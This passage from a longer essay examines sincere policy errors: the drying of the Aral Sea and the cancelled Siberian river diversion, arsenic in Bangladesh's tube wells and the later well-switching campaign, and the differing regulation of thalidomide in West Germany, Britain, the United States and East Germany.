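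The crust did not form, and toxic salts collected on a loose surface where almost nothing would grow. The wind carried off an estimated 43 million metric tons of salt a year. Soviet scientists first saw large salt storms on satellite images in 1975 and had confirmed 29 by 1981. Most of them blew toward the delta of the Amu Darya, the most densely settled land around the sea. In the delta town of Kungrad, the average May temperature rose by about 3 degrees Celsius and the October average fell by about 1. The growing season in the northern delta became ten days shorter, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

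Farming was supposed to gain from the exchange, but it also suffered losses. In 1983 Soviet researchers estimated the yearly damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles, with 42% of it in agriculture and 31% in fisheries. The total is very uncertain. A Soviet magazine article later put the losses for the whole Aral region at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles a year, without explaining how it arrived at that figure.

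The effect on health is hard to separate from that of the region's other problems. Micklin, Aladin and Plotnikov (2014), in *The Aral Sea*, report that infant mortality in Karakalpakstan, the part of Uzbekistan at the sea's southern end, rose from 45 per thousand births in 1965 to 72 in 1986. They link lung disease to the blowing salt and dust, and poor diets to the loss of fish. But they attribute the most serious health problems to bad medical care, poor sanitation and bacteria in the drinking water, and others to the pesticides and defoliants that cotton growers used. Those chemicals came with the irrigation policy, so the policy contributed to some illness that the dry seabed did not cause.

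The planners accepted the loss of the fishery in advance. Their beliefs about salt and climate were sincere errors that better chemistry and meteorology might have corrected. Their valuation was also wrong, partly because these errors left so much out of it. But even a complete list of effects would not have told them how much a fishing town was worth, and no one from those towns helped decide that.

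### The measured decline

Micklin, Aladin and colleagues (2020) compiled the following figures in another survey, *The Aral Sea*. The later figures for the sea's volume are estimates based on satellite measurements of its area.

| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salinity (grams per liter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 1971 | 60,200 | 925 | 12 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
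| 1989 | 39,734 | 364 | 30 |
| 2009 | 7,146 | 83 | 8 in the north, over 100 in the south |
| 2018 | 9,668 | 79 | 7 in the north, over 150 in the south |

The area was larger in 2018 than in 2009 because the very shallow eastern basin fills and dries with the seasons. That basin dried out completely in the summer of 2014, probably for the first time in 600 years.

Commercial fishermen caught 48,000 metric tons of fish in 1957 but were catching none by the early 1980s. Fishing and related work reportedly employed 60,000 people in the 1950s. The canneries in the two former ports, by then many kilometers from the water, stayed open for a while by processing fish from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic.

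Fishery experts had foreseen in the 1950s that salinity would rise, and planned to replace the native species with salt-tolerant ones. The right order was plankton first, then bottom-dwelling animals, and fish last. But Baltic herring arrived in 1954–56, before the new food supply was in place, and ate so much of the existing plankton that many of them later starved.

### Why visible harm did not change the policy

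Soviet specialists and the government knew about the sea's decline while the state hid it from the general public. Scientific American says the secrecy lasted until 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Party leader, revealed the decline. Soviet scientists had already described the damage in their own journals in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the State Committee on Science and Technology had run a national research program on the "Aral problem" since 1976. Secrecy kept outsiders from pressing for change, but it can't explain why officials who had the research did so little with it.

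The original forecast probably did more harm. Planners who expect a lake to shrink and have accepted this will see a falling water level as a sign that the plan is on course. Only effects they had not forecast could have made them reconsider, and the storms first appeared on satellite images about fifteen years after the sea began to fall. By then millions of people depended on the irrigation.

Over 90% of the basin's harvest came from irrigated land, and its population of nearly 40 million was growing by 2.7% a year. Central Asian party leaders and the water agencies wanted more irrigation, and Moscow gave priority to cotton, as EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* notes. The people who lost most lived in fishing towns and deltas at the far end of the rivers.

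In 1982 the government introduced limits on water use, and by 1987 the average withdrawal per hectare had fallen from 18,500 to 13,700 cubic meters. But the irrigated area grew by 17% over the same years, and Micklin thinks that the amount of water withdrawn and not returned stayed about the same. River inflow averaged 5 cubic kilometers a year from 1981 to 1985 and was reportedly close to zero in 1986. Keeping the sea at its 1987 size would have taken about 30 cubic kilometers a year.

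The Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, declared the Aral a disaster area in March 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of that year. Irrigation continued to expand under the new states and covered 8.2 million hectares by 2010, which suggests that one-party rule had not been the main obstacle to returning water to the sea. The new governments inherited the same farms, and cutting irrigation would have hurt their economies as much as it would have hurt the Soviet one.

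### The dam that brought back the northern lake

The Syr Darya flows into the northern end of the Aral and the Amu Darya into the southern. In 1987–89 the sea split in two, and water from the small northern lake began draining south through a channel. Local authorities blocked the channel with an earth dike in 1992. They repaired it several times, but a windstorm destroyed it in April 1999 and two people died. By then, blocking the channel had raised the northern lake considerably.

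Kazakhstan then built a proper dam, the Kokaral, with help from a World Bank loan. The 13-kilometer dike with concrete gates, completed in 2005, cost $23.2 million, or $85.8 million with related works along the Syr Darya. Salinity soon fell below its 1960 level, and native fish returned from the river and the delta lakes where they had survived. The catch rose from 695 metric tons in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016, according to Micklin and colleagues, although millions of fish are swept over the gates and die in the saltier water beyond.

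Trend's *Kazakhstan boosts water inflow to North Aral Sea* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's water ministry put the northern lake at 23.4 cubic kilometers on August 10, 2026, up from 18.9 in 2022. Micklin and colleagues had estimated higher volumes for earlier years, 27 cubic kilometers for 2009 and nearly 29 for 2018. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the lake lost about a third of its water between 2018 and 2022 and has since regained less than half of the loss.

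The North Aral Sea's salinity was 7.9 parts per thousand in 2026, and fishermen caught 4,200 metric tons in the first half of the year, according to Zakon.kz's *Более миллиарда кубометров воды направят в Северное Аральское море* (2026). Both figures suggest a working fishery. But only about 1.2 cubic kilometers of water reached the lake between October 2025 and August 2026, according to Trend, well below the 3.24 a year that Micklin and colleagues think it needs to stay at its intended level. The fishermen asked the minister to make farms keep to their water limits, which some were exceeding. Kazakhstan plans to rebuild the dam and raise the lake's volume to 34 cubic kilometers.

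The dam repaired some of the damage cheaply, but the restored lake covered only about 5% of the original sea's area in 2018. The repair was cheap because the Syr Darya still delivered enough water for a small lake, so farmers didn't have to give any up. Restoring the whole sea would take an inflow of 56 cubic kilometers a year for more than a century, although most of its area would return in 45 years. Inflow averaged only 8.8 cubic kilometers a year from 1992 to 2011. Irrigation accounts for 92% of the water taken from the basin's rivers, so most of the extra water would have to come from reducing irrigation.

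The Aral has recovered from a severe drying before. Late in the twentieth century, Kazakh hunters found an Islamic gravesite on the dry bottom, at a spot that had been 19 meters under water in the early 1960s. Archeologists date it and two neighboring sites to between the late thirteenth and early fifteenth centuries. People had very likely diverted the Amu Darya toward the Caspian, and the sea refilled by the mid-1600s after the river returned. The lake could probably recover again if the irrigation ended, but ending it would be very hard because tens of millions of people live on what it produces.

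### The plan to turn Siberian rivers south

In the 1980s the water ministry wanted to relieve the shortage by importing more water. Under Stalin, Soviet planners had first proposed diverting Siberian rivers to Central Asia to transform the desert. From 1960 the main purpose was to expand irrigation and the second was to help the Aral, according to Micklin's *The Siberian Water Transfer Schemes*. A Party resolution of May 1975 planned for the first water to arrive by 1985 and the whole project to be finished by 2000, according to the blog article *Pacific use of nuclear explotions* (2025).

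The first stage of the diversion would have taken 27 cubic kilometers of water a year from the Ob and the Irtysh, which drain to the Arctic, and pumped it along a canal about 2,500 kilometers long to the Amu Darya. Later stages could have raised this to 60 cubic kilometers. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, gives the canal's planned width as up to 300 meters and its cost as 32.8 billion rubles, with an expected return of up to 16% a year. According to *Perestroika*, by the American communist Sam Marcy, supporters said the water could make the Soviet Union self-sufficient in grain. A companion project would have sent northern rivers toward the Volga, and engineers set off nuclear explosions to help dig one of its canals.

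Scientists, including members of the Academy of Sciences, opposed the diversion from the time serious discussion began, though other researchers had spent years developing the plan. Some critics feared that with less fresh water the Arctic Ocean would become saltier and lose its ice, while others feared that the ice would spread because less warm river water would reach it. By October 1984 environmentalists in the Soviet Union and the West were warning that the project could disrupt weather across the Northern Hemisphere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The planners could not disprove this, and nobody could prove it before a canal was built.

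A group of Russian nationalist writers joined the scientists. They feared that losing water would damage the culture and economy of the northern regions as well as their natural environment. In the early 1980s the opposition grew into a public campaign of a kind the Soviet authorities rarely permitted, with essays in journals, letters to officials, novels and poems. The novelist Sergei Zalygin objected to the enormous cost, among other things, and in 1985 he published an article in *Kommunist*, the Party's theoretical journal. Editors of state-run publications would hardly have printed such attacks without some support from higher officials. Defending the Russian north was probably also safer for a writer than criticizing the Party itself.

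Gorbachev became Party leader in March 1985, while the engineers were working on the final design. A year later Leonard Vid, a deputy chief of the state planning agency, told reporters that the country could manage for now without the northern water. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow* described this as a victory for the writers and a major setback for Central Asian leaders. In August 1986 the Party and the government ordered an end to design and construction work but told scientists to keep studying the ecological and economic questions.

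### Was it only the cost?

Fergana says the project was cancelled chiefly for economic reasons, and there is good evidence for this. Two years after the decision, Micklin wrote that Gorbachev and his advisers regarded the transfers as a poor investment and believed that local measures would be cheaper and more effective. Vid's remark that the country could manage without the water also sounds more like a budget decision than a new concern for the environment.

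Whether the local measures were cheaper is less clear. A full program to modernize irrigation in the Aral basin could have cost 95 billion rubles, and the best-informed Soviet experts expected it to save 10 to 22 cubic kilometers of water a year. The canal was projected to deliver more water for about a third of the money. This comparison somewhat favors the canal, because modern irrigation would also have improved yields and kept salt out of the soil, and canals of this size seldom stay within their estimates. Still, leaders who cared only about the price of water would have had no obvious reason to cancel the project.

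The Chernobyl nuclear disaster is another explanation for the cancellation, but it cannot have started the retreat, because Vid had announced in March 1986 that the plan was dropped and the reactor did not explode until late April. A BBC article quoted by Slashdot calls the disaster perhaps the final blow. It cost a great deal of money and made the environment a more urgent political issue, which may have made the August decree easier to issue.

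Micklin's later study lists nationalist opposition, enormous cost, a changing political environment and the threat of environmental damage as reasons for the cancellation, but does not single out any of them as decisive. The effects of cost and dissent are hard to separate because the critics had made cost one of their main arguments. The most likely explanation is that a new leader was looking for expensive projects to cut and the critics had already made the case against this one. If they had not campaigned, he might have postponed the canal and kept the design. The campaign might also have gone on for years under the previous leadership while the engineers started digging.

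The canal's critics succeeded with forecasts alone, while the scientists who studied the Aral had storms and empty fishing nets as evidence and achieved far less. The critics had access to the national press. They were also asking for much less, since no farm yet depended on Siberian water and the government could still cancel the canal with little loss. Returning water to the Aral would have meant taking it from fields that people already relied on for their living.

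Nobody knows whether the canal would have been a catastrophe. Most of its water would have gone to irrigation, but it would have helped the sea somewhat. Micklin himself thought in 1988 that saving the Aral might require the canal. That March the president of Uzbekistan's Academy of Sciences said publicly that the region's problems could not be solved without Siberian water, and in April Gorbachev reportedly agreed to a new feasibility study. The idea still has supporters, but no one has done the research needed to revive it, according to Aleksandr Puzanov, a Siberian water scientist quoted in *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now 'More a Political Slogan* (Goble 2026).

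## Arsenic in the tube wells of Bangladesh

Most of the wells that poisoned people in Bangladesh belonged to the families who drank from them. Germs in the country's ponds and rivers had long killed infants and young children through diarrhea. In the 1970s the United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF) and the government's Department of Public Health Engineering began sinking tube wells to replace this water. A tube well is a pipe 5 centimeters wide, usually less than 200 meters deep, with a hand pump on top. In the 1980s private drillers took over much of the work and installed millions more. By the late 1990s three out of four wells were private, according to Smith, Lingas and Rahman's "Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh" (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 2000). The error thus spread across the country without a central authority imposing it.

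The tube wells worked as their sponsors had hoped. Caldwell (2002), in *Tubewells and arsenic in Bangladesh*, reports that 94% of rural people switched to them and ranks the resulting fall in disease and death among the developing world's great public health successes. But much of the new water contained arsenic, which has no taste or smell.

### How arsenic gets into the groundwater

Kinniburgh and Smedley (2001), in *Arsenic contamination of groundwater in Bangladesh*, trace the arsenic to iron oxides, the minerals in rust, which rivers carry with their mud and sand. The oxides pick up arsenic from the river water. After the sediment settles on the delta and fresh layers bury it, the oxygen underground runs out. Some of the oxides then dissolve, and their arsenic passes into the groundwater. This probably happened thousands of years ago. Kinniburgh and Smedley present the explanation as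 a hypothesis and say the details are poorly understood. They found no evidence for a rival theory that recent pumping for irrigation had released the arsenic by lowering the water table.

If they are right, the water was already poisonous before the wells were drilled, and the wells gave people access to it. Surface water contains almost no arsenic, and hand-dug wells usually contain little. Older sediments, mostly deeper than 150 meters, are also nearly free of it. Most tube wells drew from between 10 and 50 meters, in the young sediments where the arsenic is.

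A laboratory could easily have found the arsenic, but standard water tests covered a fixed list of substances that did not include it. Smith and colleagues explain that it was left out because nobody then regarded it as a problem in water supplies. According to the British Geological Survey, no survey of water quality in Bangladesh measured arsenic until around 1997.

People also did not fall ill soon enough to raise the alarm. Arsenic typically takes about ten years to damage the skin and more than twenty to cause cancer, so a village that got its first well in 1975 would have seen its first skin patients around 1985 and its first cancers after 1995. Families could see within a year or two that their children had less diarrhea, so they had good reason to buy more wells in the decade before the harm became visible.

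### Warnings from West Bengal

In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified patients with dark patches on their chests and limbs and hard growths on their palms and soles. They came from West Bengal, the Indian state next to Bangladesh, and tests of their well water confirmed that arsenic was the cause. By 1987 several patients had come from Bangladesh. The land on both sides of the border is similar, but *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* reports that nobody expected the same problem in Bangladesh until 1993, when the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the possibility. That year the Department of Public Health Engineering found arsenic in four wells in Nawabganj, a district on the Indian border.

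Nobody appears to have punished Saha or tried to silence him. But he had no authority in Bangladesh, and the department with authority there was installing wells.

Officials were slow to act even after 1993. According to Banglapedia, a wider search began only after a conference in Calcutta in February 1995. For a 1996 report, the WHO could collect only 400 measurements, about half of them above Bangladesh's legal limit of 50 micrograms per liter; the WHO's own guideline is 10. UNICEF still counted tube wells as "safe" water in its country report, where it announced that by 1997 the country had passed its target of giving 80% of people access to safe water. The target measured how many people had a well or a tap, so the country could meet it even if the water was poisonous.

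The first health surveys probably missed many of the sick. A survey authorized by the government in 1997 covered 200 villages already known to have contaminated wells and found skin lesions in 1,802 of 469,424 people, or 0.4%. A more detailed study of four contaminated villages found them in 430 of 1,481 adults, or 29%. Those four villages may have been worse affected, and the larger survey included children, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

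Smith, who had advised the WHO in Bangladesh in 1997 and 1998, wanted the government to declare an emergency and act before the surveys were finished. Three years after his first visit, the rapid response team had reached only a few hundred villages. Nationwide testing began in 1999, sixteen years after Saha saw his first patients and six years after arsenic was first detected in Bangladesh.

### Who had a duty to look?

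In 1991 geologists from the British Geological Survey sampled groundwater in central and northeastern Bangladesh, with money from the British aid budget. They measured 31 elements but not arsenic, and published their report in 1992. Binod Sutradhar, a villager from Brahmanbaria, east of Dhaka, later sued the survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council. He said the report had led health authorities to think the water was safe, and that he had developed arsenic poisoning as a result. His was a test case, and *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a law journal note, reports that 699 other villagers had the same injury.

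Sutradhar's lawyers argued that leaving arsenic out of the report amounted to telling the authorities they need not test for it. The council answered that the report had listed every element it covered and that nobody had asked the geologists to certify the water as fit to drink. Mahmudur Rahman, a member of Bangladesh's national arsenic committee, told the Mail & Guardian that the British team were knowledgeable people who could not deny responsibility. He pointed out that international guidelines on arsenic testing already existed.

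A judge allowed the claim to go to trial, but the Court of Appeal struck it out, and in July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision. The Lords accepted Sutradhar's version of the facts for the sake of argument and still called his case hopeless. English law requires proximity, meaning a close enough relationship between the person accused of negligence and the person harmed. According to Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council*, the Lords reasoned that the council had neither authority nor practical control over the water supply. They also worried that a ruling for Sutradhar would expose scientists to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. According to an opinion quoted in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, he would also have had difficulty showing that the geologists were negligent in not questioning the "current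 orthodoxy" that such tests were unnecessary.

The Lords found that the defendant owed Sutradhar no duty, but they did not decide whether the Bangladeshi government or UNICEF should have tested the wells, because he had sued neither. If responsibility follows control, the government was partly responsible for the wells it had installed, and households were responsible for most of the others. Those households had no laboratory to test the water and no reason to think they needed one. Bangladesh had no institutional check that could keep a well closed until someone had tested it.

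An arsenic test in 1991 would have come only two years before the first official detection. It might still have saved more than two years, because results from a survey of two whole regions would have been harder to treat as a local oddity than results from four wells in one district.

### The national survey

The British Geological Survey returned in 1998 to conduct a survey with the Department of Public Health Engineering, and Kinniburgh and Smedley edited the report. The teams took water from 3,534 wells in 61 of the country's 64 districts, about one well for every 37 square kilometers. They chose the wells without regard to earlier arsenic results and analyzed most of the samples in Britain.

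| Depth of well | Over 50 micrograms per liter | Over 10 micrograms per liter |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 150 meters | 27% | 46% |
| 150 meters or more | 1% | 5% |

From these results the survey team estimated that 35 million people were drinking water with arsenic above the Bangladeshi limit, and 57 million above the WHO guideline. A second method gave 28 million and 46 million. The country had about 125 million people at the time. Most of the sampled wells were government wells, which the team believed were typical of the rest.

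Arsenic levels varied widely from place to place. In Chandpur district 90% of the sampled wells were over the limit, while in Thakurgaon none were. Neighboring wells could differ almost as much. In the village of Mandari the team tested 239 wells in six days and found between 6 and 707 micrograms per liter in the shallow ones. The villagers had not known there was any arsenic. Because one well's level was a poor guide to the next, the only way to find the contaminated ones was to test every well, and the country had between 6 and 11 million.

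### What the arsenic did

Smith and colleagues had to predict deaths from other countries' experience because most of the wells in Bangladesh were still too new to have caused many cancers. In northern Chile, where people had drunk water with about 500 micrograms of arsenic per liter for ten to twenty years, arsenic caused 5 to 10% of all deaths among people over 30. Deaths remained elevated for forty years after the worst exposure began. The United States National Research Council thought a cancer risk of 1 in 100 was quite possible at 50 micrograms per liter, which would mean 350,000 cancers among 35 million people. That figure could be too low because many wells contained far more than 50 micrograms per liter, or too high because many people stopped drinking from them.

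A later study followed more than 10,000 adults in Araihazar, Bangladesh, and was published in *The Lancet* in 2010. It led to the widely repeated claim that one in five deaths in the country was associated with arsenic in well water, as in Medical Xpress' *New study links 1 in 5 deaths in Bangladesh to arsenic* (2010). Four economists, Buchmann, Field and colleagues, dispute this in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (2019). They point out that villages in Araihazar with clean wells were also richer, with 42% more assets. Richer people tend to live longer whatever they drink, so a comparison that ignores village wealth will attribute to arsenic some of the deaths that poverty caused.

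Fen Wu of New York University and colleagues followed the same area for longer and published their results in *JAMA* in November 2025. HealthDay's *Reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality* (2025) reports that they studied 10,977 adults who had enrolled between 2000 and 2002. They measured the arsenic in each person's urine up to five times by 2018 and recorded deaths until 2022. Over that time, the arsenic in the area's wells fell by about 70% on average. People whose own exposure fell had a 54% lower risk of dying from chronic disease, according to Particle.news' *Cutting Arsenic in Drinking Water Halves Chronic-Disease Mortality, Landmark Bangladesh Study Finds*. Their risk of death was 57% lower for heart and circulatory disease and 49% lower for cancer. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Lower arsenic drinking water reduces death risk even after years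 chronic exposure* adds that the more exposure fell, the more the risk fell, and that people who kept drinking high-arsenic water saw no improvement.

Urine shows how much arsenic each person swallowed, so this is better evidence than a comparison of wells. But nobody assigned the clean wells at random, and families who switched may have been better off or more careful about their health in other ways. If even half of the effect is real, people who have drunk arsenic for years gain a great deal by stopping, and the harm is less permanent than the long delays suggest.

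### Did leaving the wells kill children?

From 1999, testers painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million safe ones green, and urged families to stop drinking from the red ones. About 20% of the population changed their water source. But the wells had been sunk to protect people from germs in surface water, and that danger remained. A family that gave up the pump in its yard had to use ponds again or carry water from farther away and store it, and stored water picks up germs from hands and cups.

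Buchmann and colleagues studied whether switching wells had increased child deaths in Barisal, one of the most contaminated districts. In 2007 they surveyed 3,160 households in 162 villages about every child born to them, and in 2009 they tested the nearest shallow well to each home. Because arsenic varies so much over short distances, some households had a contaminated well nearby while otherwise similar households in the same village did not. The researchers compared how child deaths changed in the two groups after 2000. Only the households near contaminated wells had been told to switch, so if their child deaths rose relative to the other group's, switching was the likely cause.

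| Death before age | Usual deaths per 100 children | Extra deaths per 100 after switching | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

The headline result, a 46% rise in deaths before age five, comes from the last row. The standard error measures how far chance could move an estimate, and the result for babies under one is uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Distance to clean water also seemed to matter. Child deaths rose sharply where there was no deep well within 400 meters of the home, and rose less where there were several. That fits the explanation, but for deaths before age five, this pattern is also too uncertain to rule out chance once the researchers allow for differences among families.

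The size of the effect is hard to believe. Diarrhea caused about a quarter of deaths under five in 2000, so for diarrhea alone to raise total deaths by 46%, deaths from it would have had to almost triple. Buchmann and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that abandoning shallow wells would raise the risk of diarrheal disease by 20%. The usual death rates in the table are also puzzling. Taken at face value, they mean more children died between their second and fifth birthdays than before their second, although small children are normally most at risk in their first year. The study has circulated since at least 2011, when *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Field, Glennerster and Hussam 2011) presented a first version, and the 2019 version had still not gone through peer review.

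Other research found the opposite for babies. Ideas for India's *Water quality awareness and behaviour change* describes a study of the same national campaign in which mothers in contaminated areas became more likely to feed their babies only breast milk and breastfed for longer, and infant health improved. Both findings can be true if breast milk protected babies from water from the new sources while older children had to drink it. Jamil cites evidence that exposure to arsenic in the womb increases infant deaths and that arsenic in well water impairs children's intellectual function, so keeping the old wells would not have been safe for children either.

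Buchmann and colleagues also report that after 2000, adults in homes with contaminated wells were 27% more likely to die in a given year than other adults in the same villages, with no such gap before. They blame the switch for this as well and conclude that arsenic itself had little effect on adult deaths. But the *JAMA* study is the better guide for adults. Many families had been drinking from these wells since the 1980s, so cancers caused by arsenic would have begun to appear at about the same time as the gap. Buchmann and colleagues also collected ages at death from only 53% of households.

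Some children quite likely died because their families moved to dirtier water, but nobody has a reliable number. Many of these deaths were probably avoidable. Around Araihazar, 88% of contaminated wells stood within 100 meters of a clean one, and Smith and colleagues had recommended sending people to a neighbor's safe well first because that required the smallest change in their habits. Deep wells were another good option where the ground allowed them, but they cost about $800 each, four times as much as a shallow well, and few families could afford one. Yet the government's 2004 arsenic policy favored surface water over groundwater. Buchmann and colleagues attribute this to an unfounded fear that the deep water contained arsenic too. The national survey had found three years earlier that 99% of deep wells met the legal limit, so experts seem to have made a second sincere error while trying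 to correct the first.

### Exposure today

The number of people drinking contaminated water has fallen but was still very large in 2012–13. An estimated 20 million people then regularly drank water with arsenic levels above the Bangladeshi limit, and 40 million drank water above the WHO guideline, according to *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*.

Prothom Alo's *14pc tube wells in Bangladesh contain excessive arsenic* reports that a more recent government project tested 5.43 million tube wells and found 13.9% over the limit. The national survey had found about twice that share among shallow wells, although the two projects chose their wells differently. In Chandpur the share had fallen from 90% to 51%. The project's director credited greater public awareness and a decline in the number of shallow wells. The test results do not show how many families still drink from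 the 755,548 wells that failed.

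## Thalidomide in four countries

Bangladesh had no gatekeeper for its wells. Only some countries had one for thalidomide, a sleeping pill from West Germany, which allows a natural comparison. Companies sold the drug in West Germany from 1957 and in Britain from 1958. An American regulator withheld approval, and East Germany never sold it.

Thalidomide taken early in pregnancy could stop a baby's arms and legs from growing, a deformity called phocomelia, or damage the ears, heart and other organs. *Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017) cites estimates of up to 10,000 injured children worldwide, about half of them in West Germany. American officials found 17. The totals remain uncertain because doctors can overlook damage to internal organs, and West Germany did not require anyone to report cases.

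### What the makers and doctors believed

Chemists at Grünenthal, a drug company in the Rhineland, made thalidomide in the early 1950s and published their animal tests in 1956. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, describes how they measured sleep. They hung a cage of eight mice from a spring, so that each movement dipped a wire into acid, closed an electric circuit and produced a little hydrogen. Less movement produced less hydrogen. The researchers counted the mice as asleep when their activity fell by half, even if all of them were still awake.

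They compared doses of thalidomide and other sedatives in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The lethal dose is the dose that kills half the animals, and the last column shows the lethal dose divided by the sleeping dose.

| Drug | Smallest sleeping dose | Lethal dose | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 100 | over 5,000 | over 50 |
| Valamin | 50 | 725 | 14.5 |
| Doriden | 75 | 600 | 8 |
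| Luminal | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |

Luminal is a barbiturate. Barbiturates were the usual sleeping pills of the time, and people regularly died of overdoses, so a sedative that seemed impossible to overdose on was attractive. But thalidomide hardly dissolves in water and animals absorb it poorly, so a mouse that survived a huge dose may have absorbed very little of it.

Grünenthal began testing thalidomide on people in the spring of 1955. It needed no formal permission, and there was no standard procedure for such trials. The doctors reported good results, but they did not search thoroughly for side effects, and their trials were too short to reveal any that developed slowly. One published study covered nursing mothers, but nobody had studied women in early pregnancy.

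Grünenthal's own employees seem to have trusted the drug. One gave it to his pregnant wife before it went on sale, and their daughter, born without ears at Christmas 1956, was the first known victim. An American heart specialist who toured Germany in 1962 noticed that several of the injured children had parents working for the drug firms.

Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in October 1957 and sent circulars to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists, recommending it for sleeplessness, anxiety, menopausal problems and much else. About five million West Germans took it. By the spring of 1960 only aspirin sold better.

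### Why the birth defects went unnoticed

Doctors usually recognize a poison by its effects on the person who takes it. Thalidomide injured the baby at doses that merely made the mother drowsy, and only between about the 27th and 40th days after conception. Standard animal tests would probably have missed the effect even if Grünenthal had used pregnant mice. Researchers later found that New Zealand White rabbits react to thalidomide much as humans do, but mice do not.

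Individual doctors also saw few cases. In Hamburg the new deformities affected about 1 newborn in 600, so a doctor who delivered a few hundred babies a year might see one or none. German doctors described the pattern as a new type of malformation in 1960, and an increase became obvious in many places in 1961. Doctors suspected faulty genes, food preservatives and radioactive fallout. Mothers had trouble remembering what they had taken months earlier, and according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, some did not mention thalidomide because they considered it a harmless sleeping pill. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, so their doctors often had no record of it either.

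The researcher H. Weicker might have identified thalidomide as the cause if he had had correct information about its use in the United States. He wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities, and only one center, in Cincinnati, had. Merrell, the company that hoped to sell thalidomide in the United States, was based in Cincinnati and was already giving the drug to doctors there. But Weicker had been led to believe that American pharmacies sold it everywhere, so he concluded that it could not be the cause, since cases would then have appeared across the country. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tells this story in a memoir published by the agency. She adds that a letter from the German company gave the same false impression.

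Doctors found a very large effect once they compared the right groups. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* in December 1961 that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had found multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. In Germany, the pediatrician Widukind Lenz reached the same conclusion by investigating cases around Hamburg. He telephoned Grünenthal on November 15, 1961. A newspaper published his suspicion on November 26, and the company withdrew Contergan the next day.

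Affected births continued for months. A woman who was in the dangerous two weeks of pregnancy when she took a tablet on November 27 would have given birth in July 1962. Some families also still had tablets at home. Ruthenberg reports more than 900 new victims registered in 1962 and 14 more between 1963 and 1967.

The same delay had existed since the launch, because each month's births reflected what women had taken about eight months earlier. By the company's figures, 350,000 people a day took Contergan at the end of 1959, 700,000 in October 1960 and about a million a year later. Daily use nearly tripled while the evidence from earlier users was still arriving.

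### Who could say no?

| Country | Who could refuse the drug before sale | What the maker had to show | What happened if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Nobody | No proof of safety | The drug went on sale |
| Britain | Nobody | No proof of safety | The drug went on sale |
| United States | FDA reviewers | Evidence of safety | The drug went on sale after 60 days |
| East Germany | The Ministry of Health, advised by experts | Enough to satisfy the ministry | The drug stayed off the market |

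According to *History*, a page by the German drug regulator BfArM, West German companies only had to register their medicines. The authorities could restrict a drug to prescription, but they usually did so after patients had been harmed. West Germany's first national drug law took effect in 1961, a few months before the scandal, and many experts considered it a great achievement. It required companies to get a permit to manufacture drugs, but according to Nickel (2025), in *Arzneimittel-Zulassungsrecht I*, the drugs themselves still only had to be registered.

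Britain did not require drugs to be licensed either. The Distillers Company sold thalidomide there as Distaval, and no official could demand to see its evidence first. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which companies consulted voluntarily, and the Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory.

As far as Kelsey knew, British pharmacies never sold thalidomide over the counter, so the main safeguard there was the family doctor. One of these doctors, Leslie Florence, reported in a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of December 31, 1960, that patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that might be permanent. Florence could stop prescribing the drug and warn his colleagues, but he could not make anyone else stop, and British sales continued for another eleven months.

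Sweden's experience also suggests that requiring a prescription gave weak protection. Swedish patients needed one from the start, yet more than 100 children were born with phocomelia in a country of 7.5 million. Swedish doctors could not protect patients from a danger that none of them knew about. When Grünenthal withdrew the drug, the news reports used only the German brand name, so many Swedes did not realize that their tablets contained the same substance.

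### Kelsey's file

In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed 107 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug was automatically approved. A reviewer who was not satisfied had to write to the company listing what was missing, and another 60 days began when the company sent its answer. Officials reminded reviewers on the 59th day, and Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, had heard that a drug once reached the market because somebody forgot.

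The agency had only about a dozen doctors to review applications, many of them part-time, and it had not always backed them. Barbara Moulton, who had held a similar post, complained that her colleagues were too friendly with drug companies and were letting through drugs they should have stopped. Her superiors reprimanded her, and in the summer of 1960 she resigned and told a Senate committee what had happened.

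Kelsey started work that August. She had degrees in medicine and pharmacology and had reviewed research papers for a medical journal. As a student she had helped identify the ingredient that caused the 107 deaths. During the war she had studied how rabbits break down the malaria drug quinine, and found that pregnant rabbits broke it down less well than other rabbits and that embryos could not break it down at all.

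Scientific American's *The Devil in the Details, Chapter One* dates Merrell's thalidomide application to September 8, 1960, while the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) gives September 12. It was the second application Kelsey received. Her supervisors gave it to her, their newest reviewer, because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill that Europeans had used for three years.

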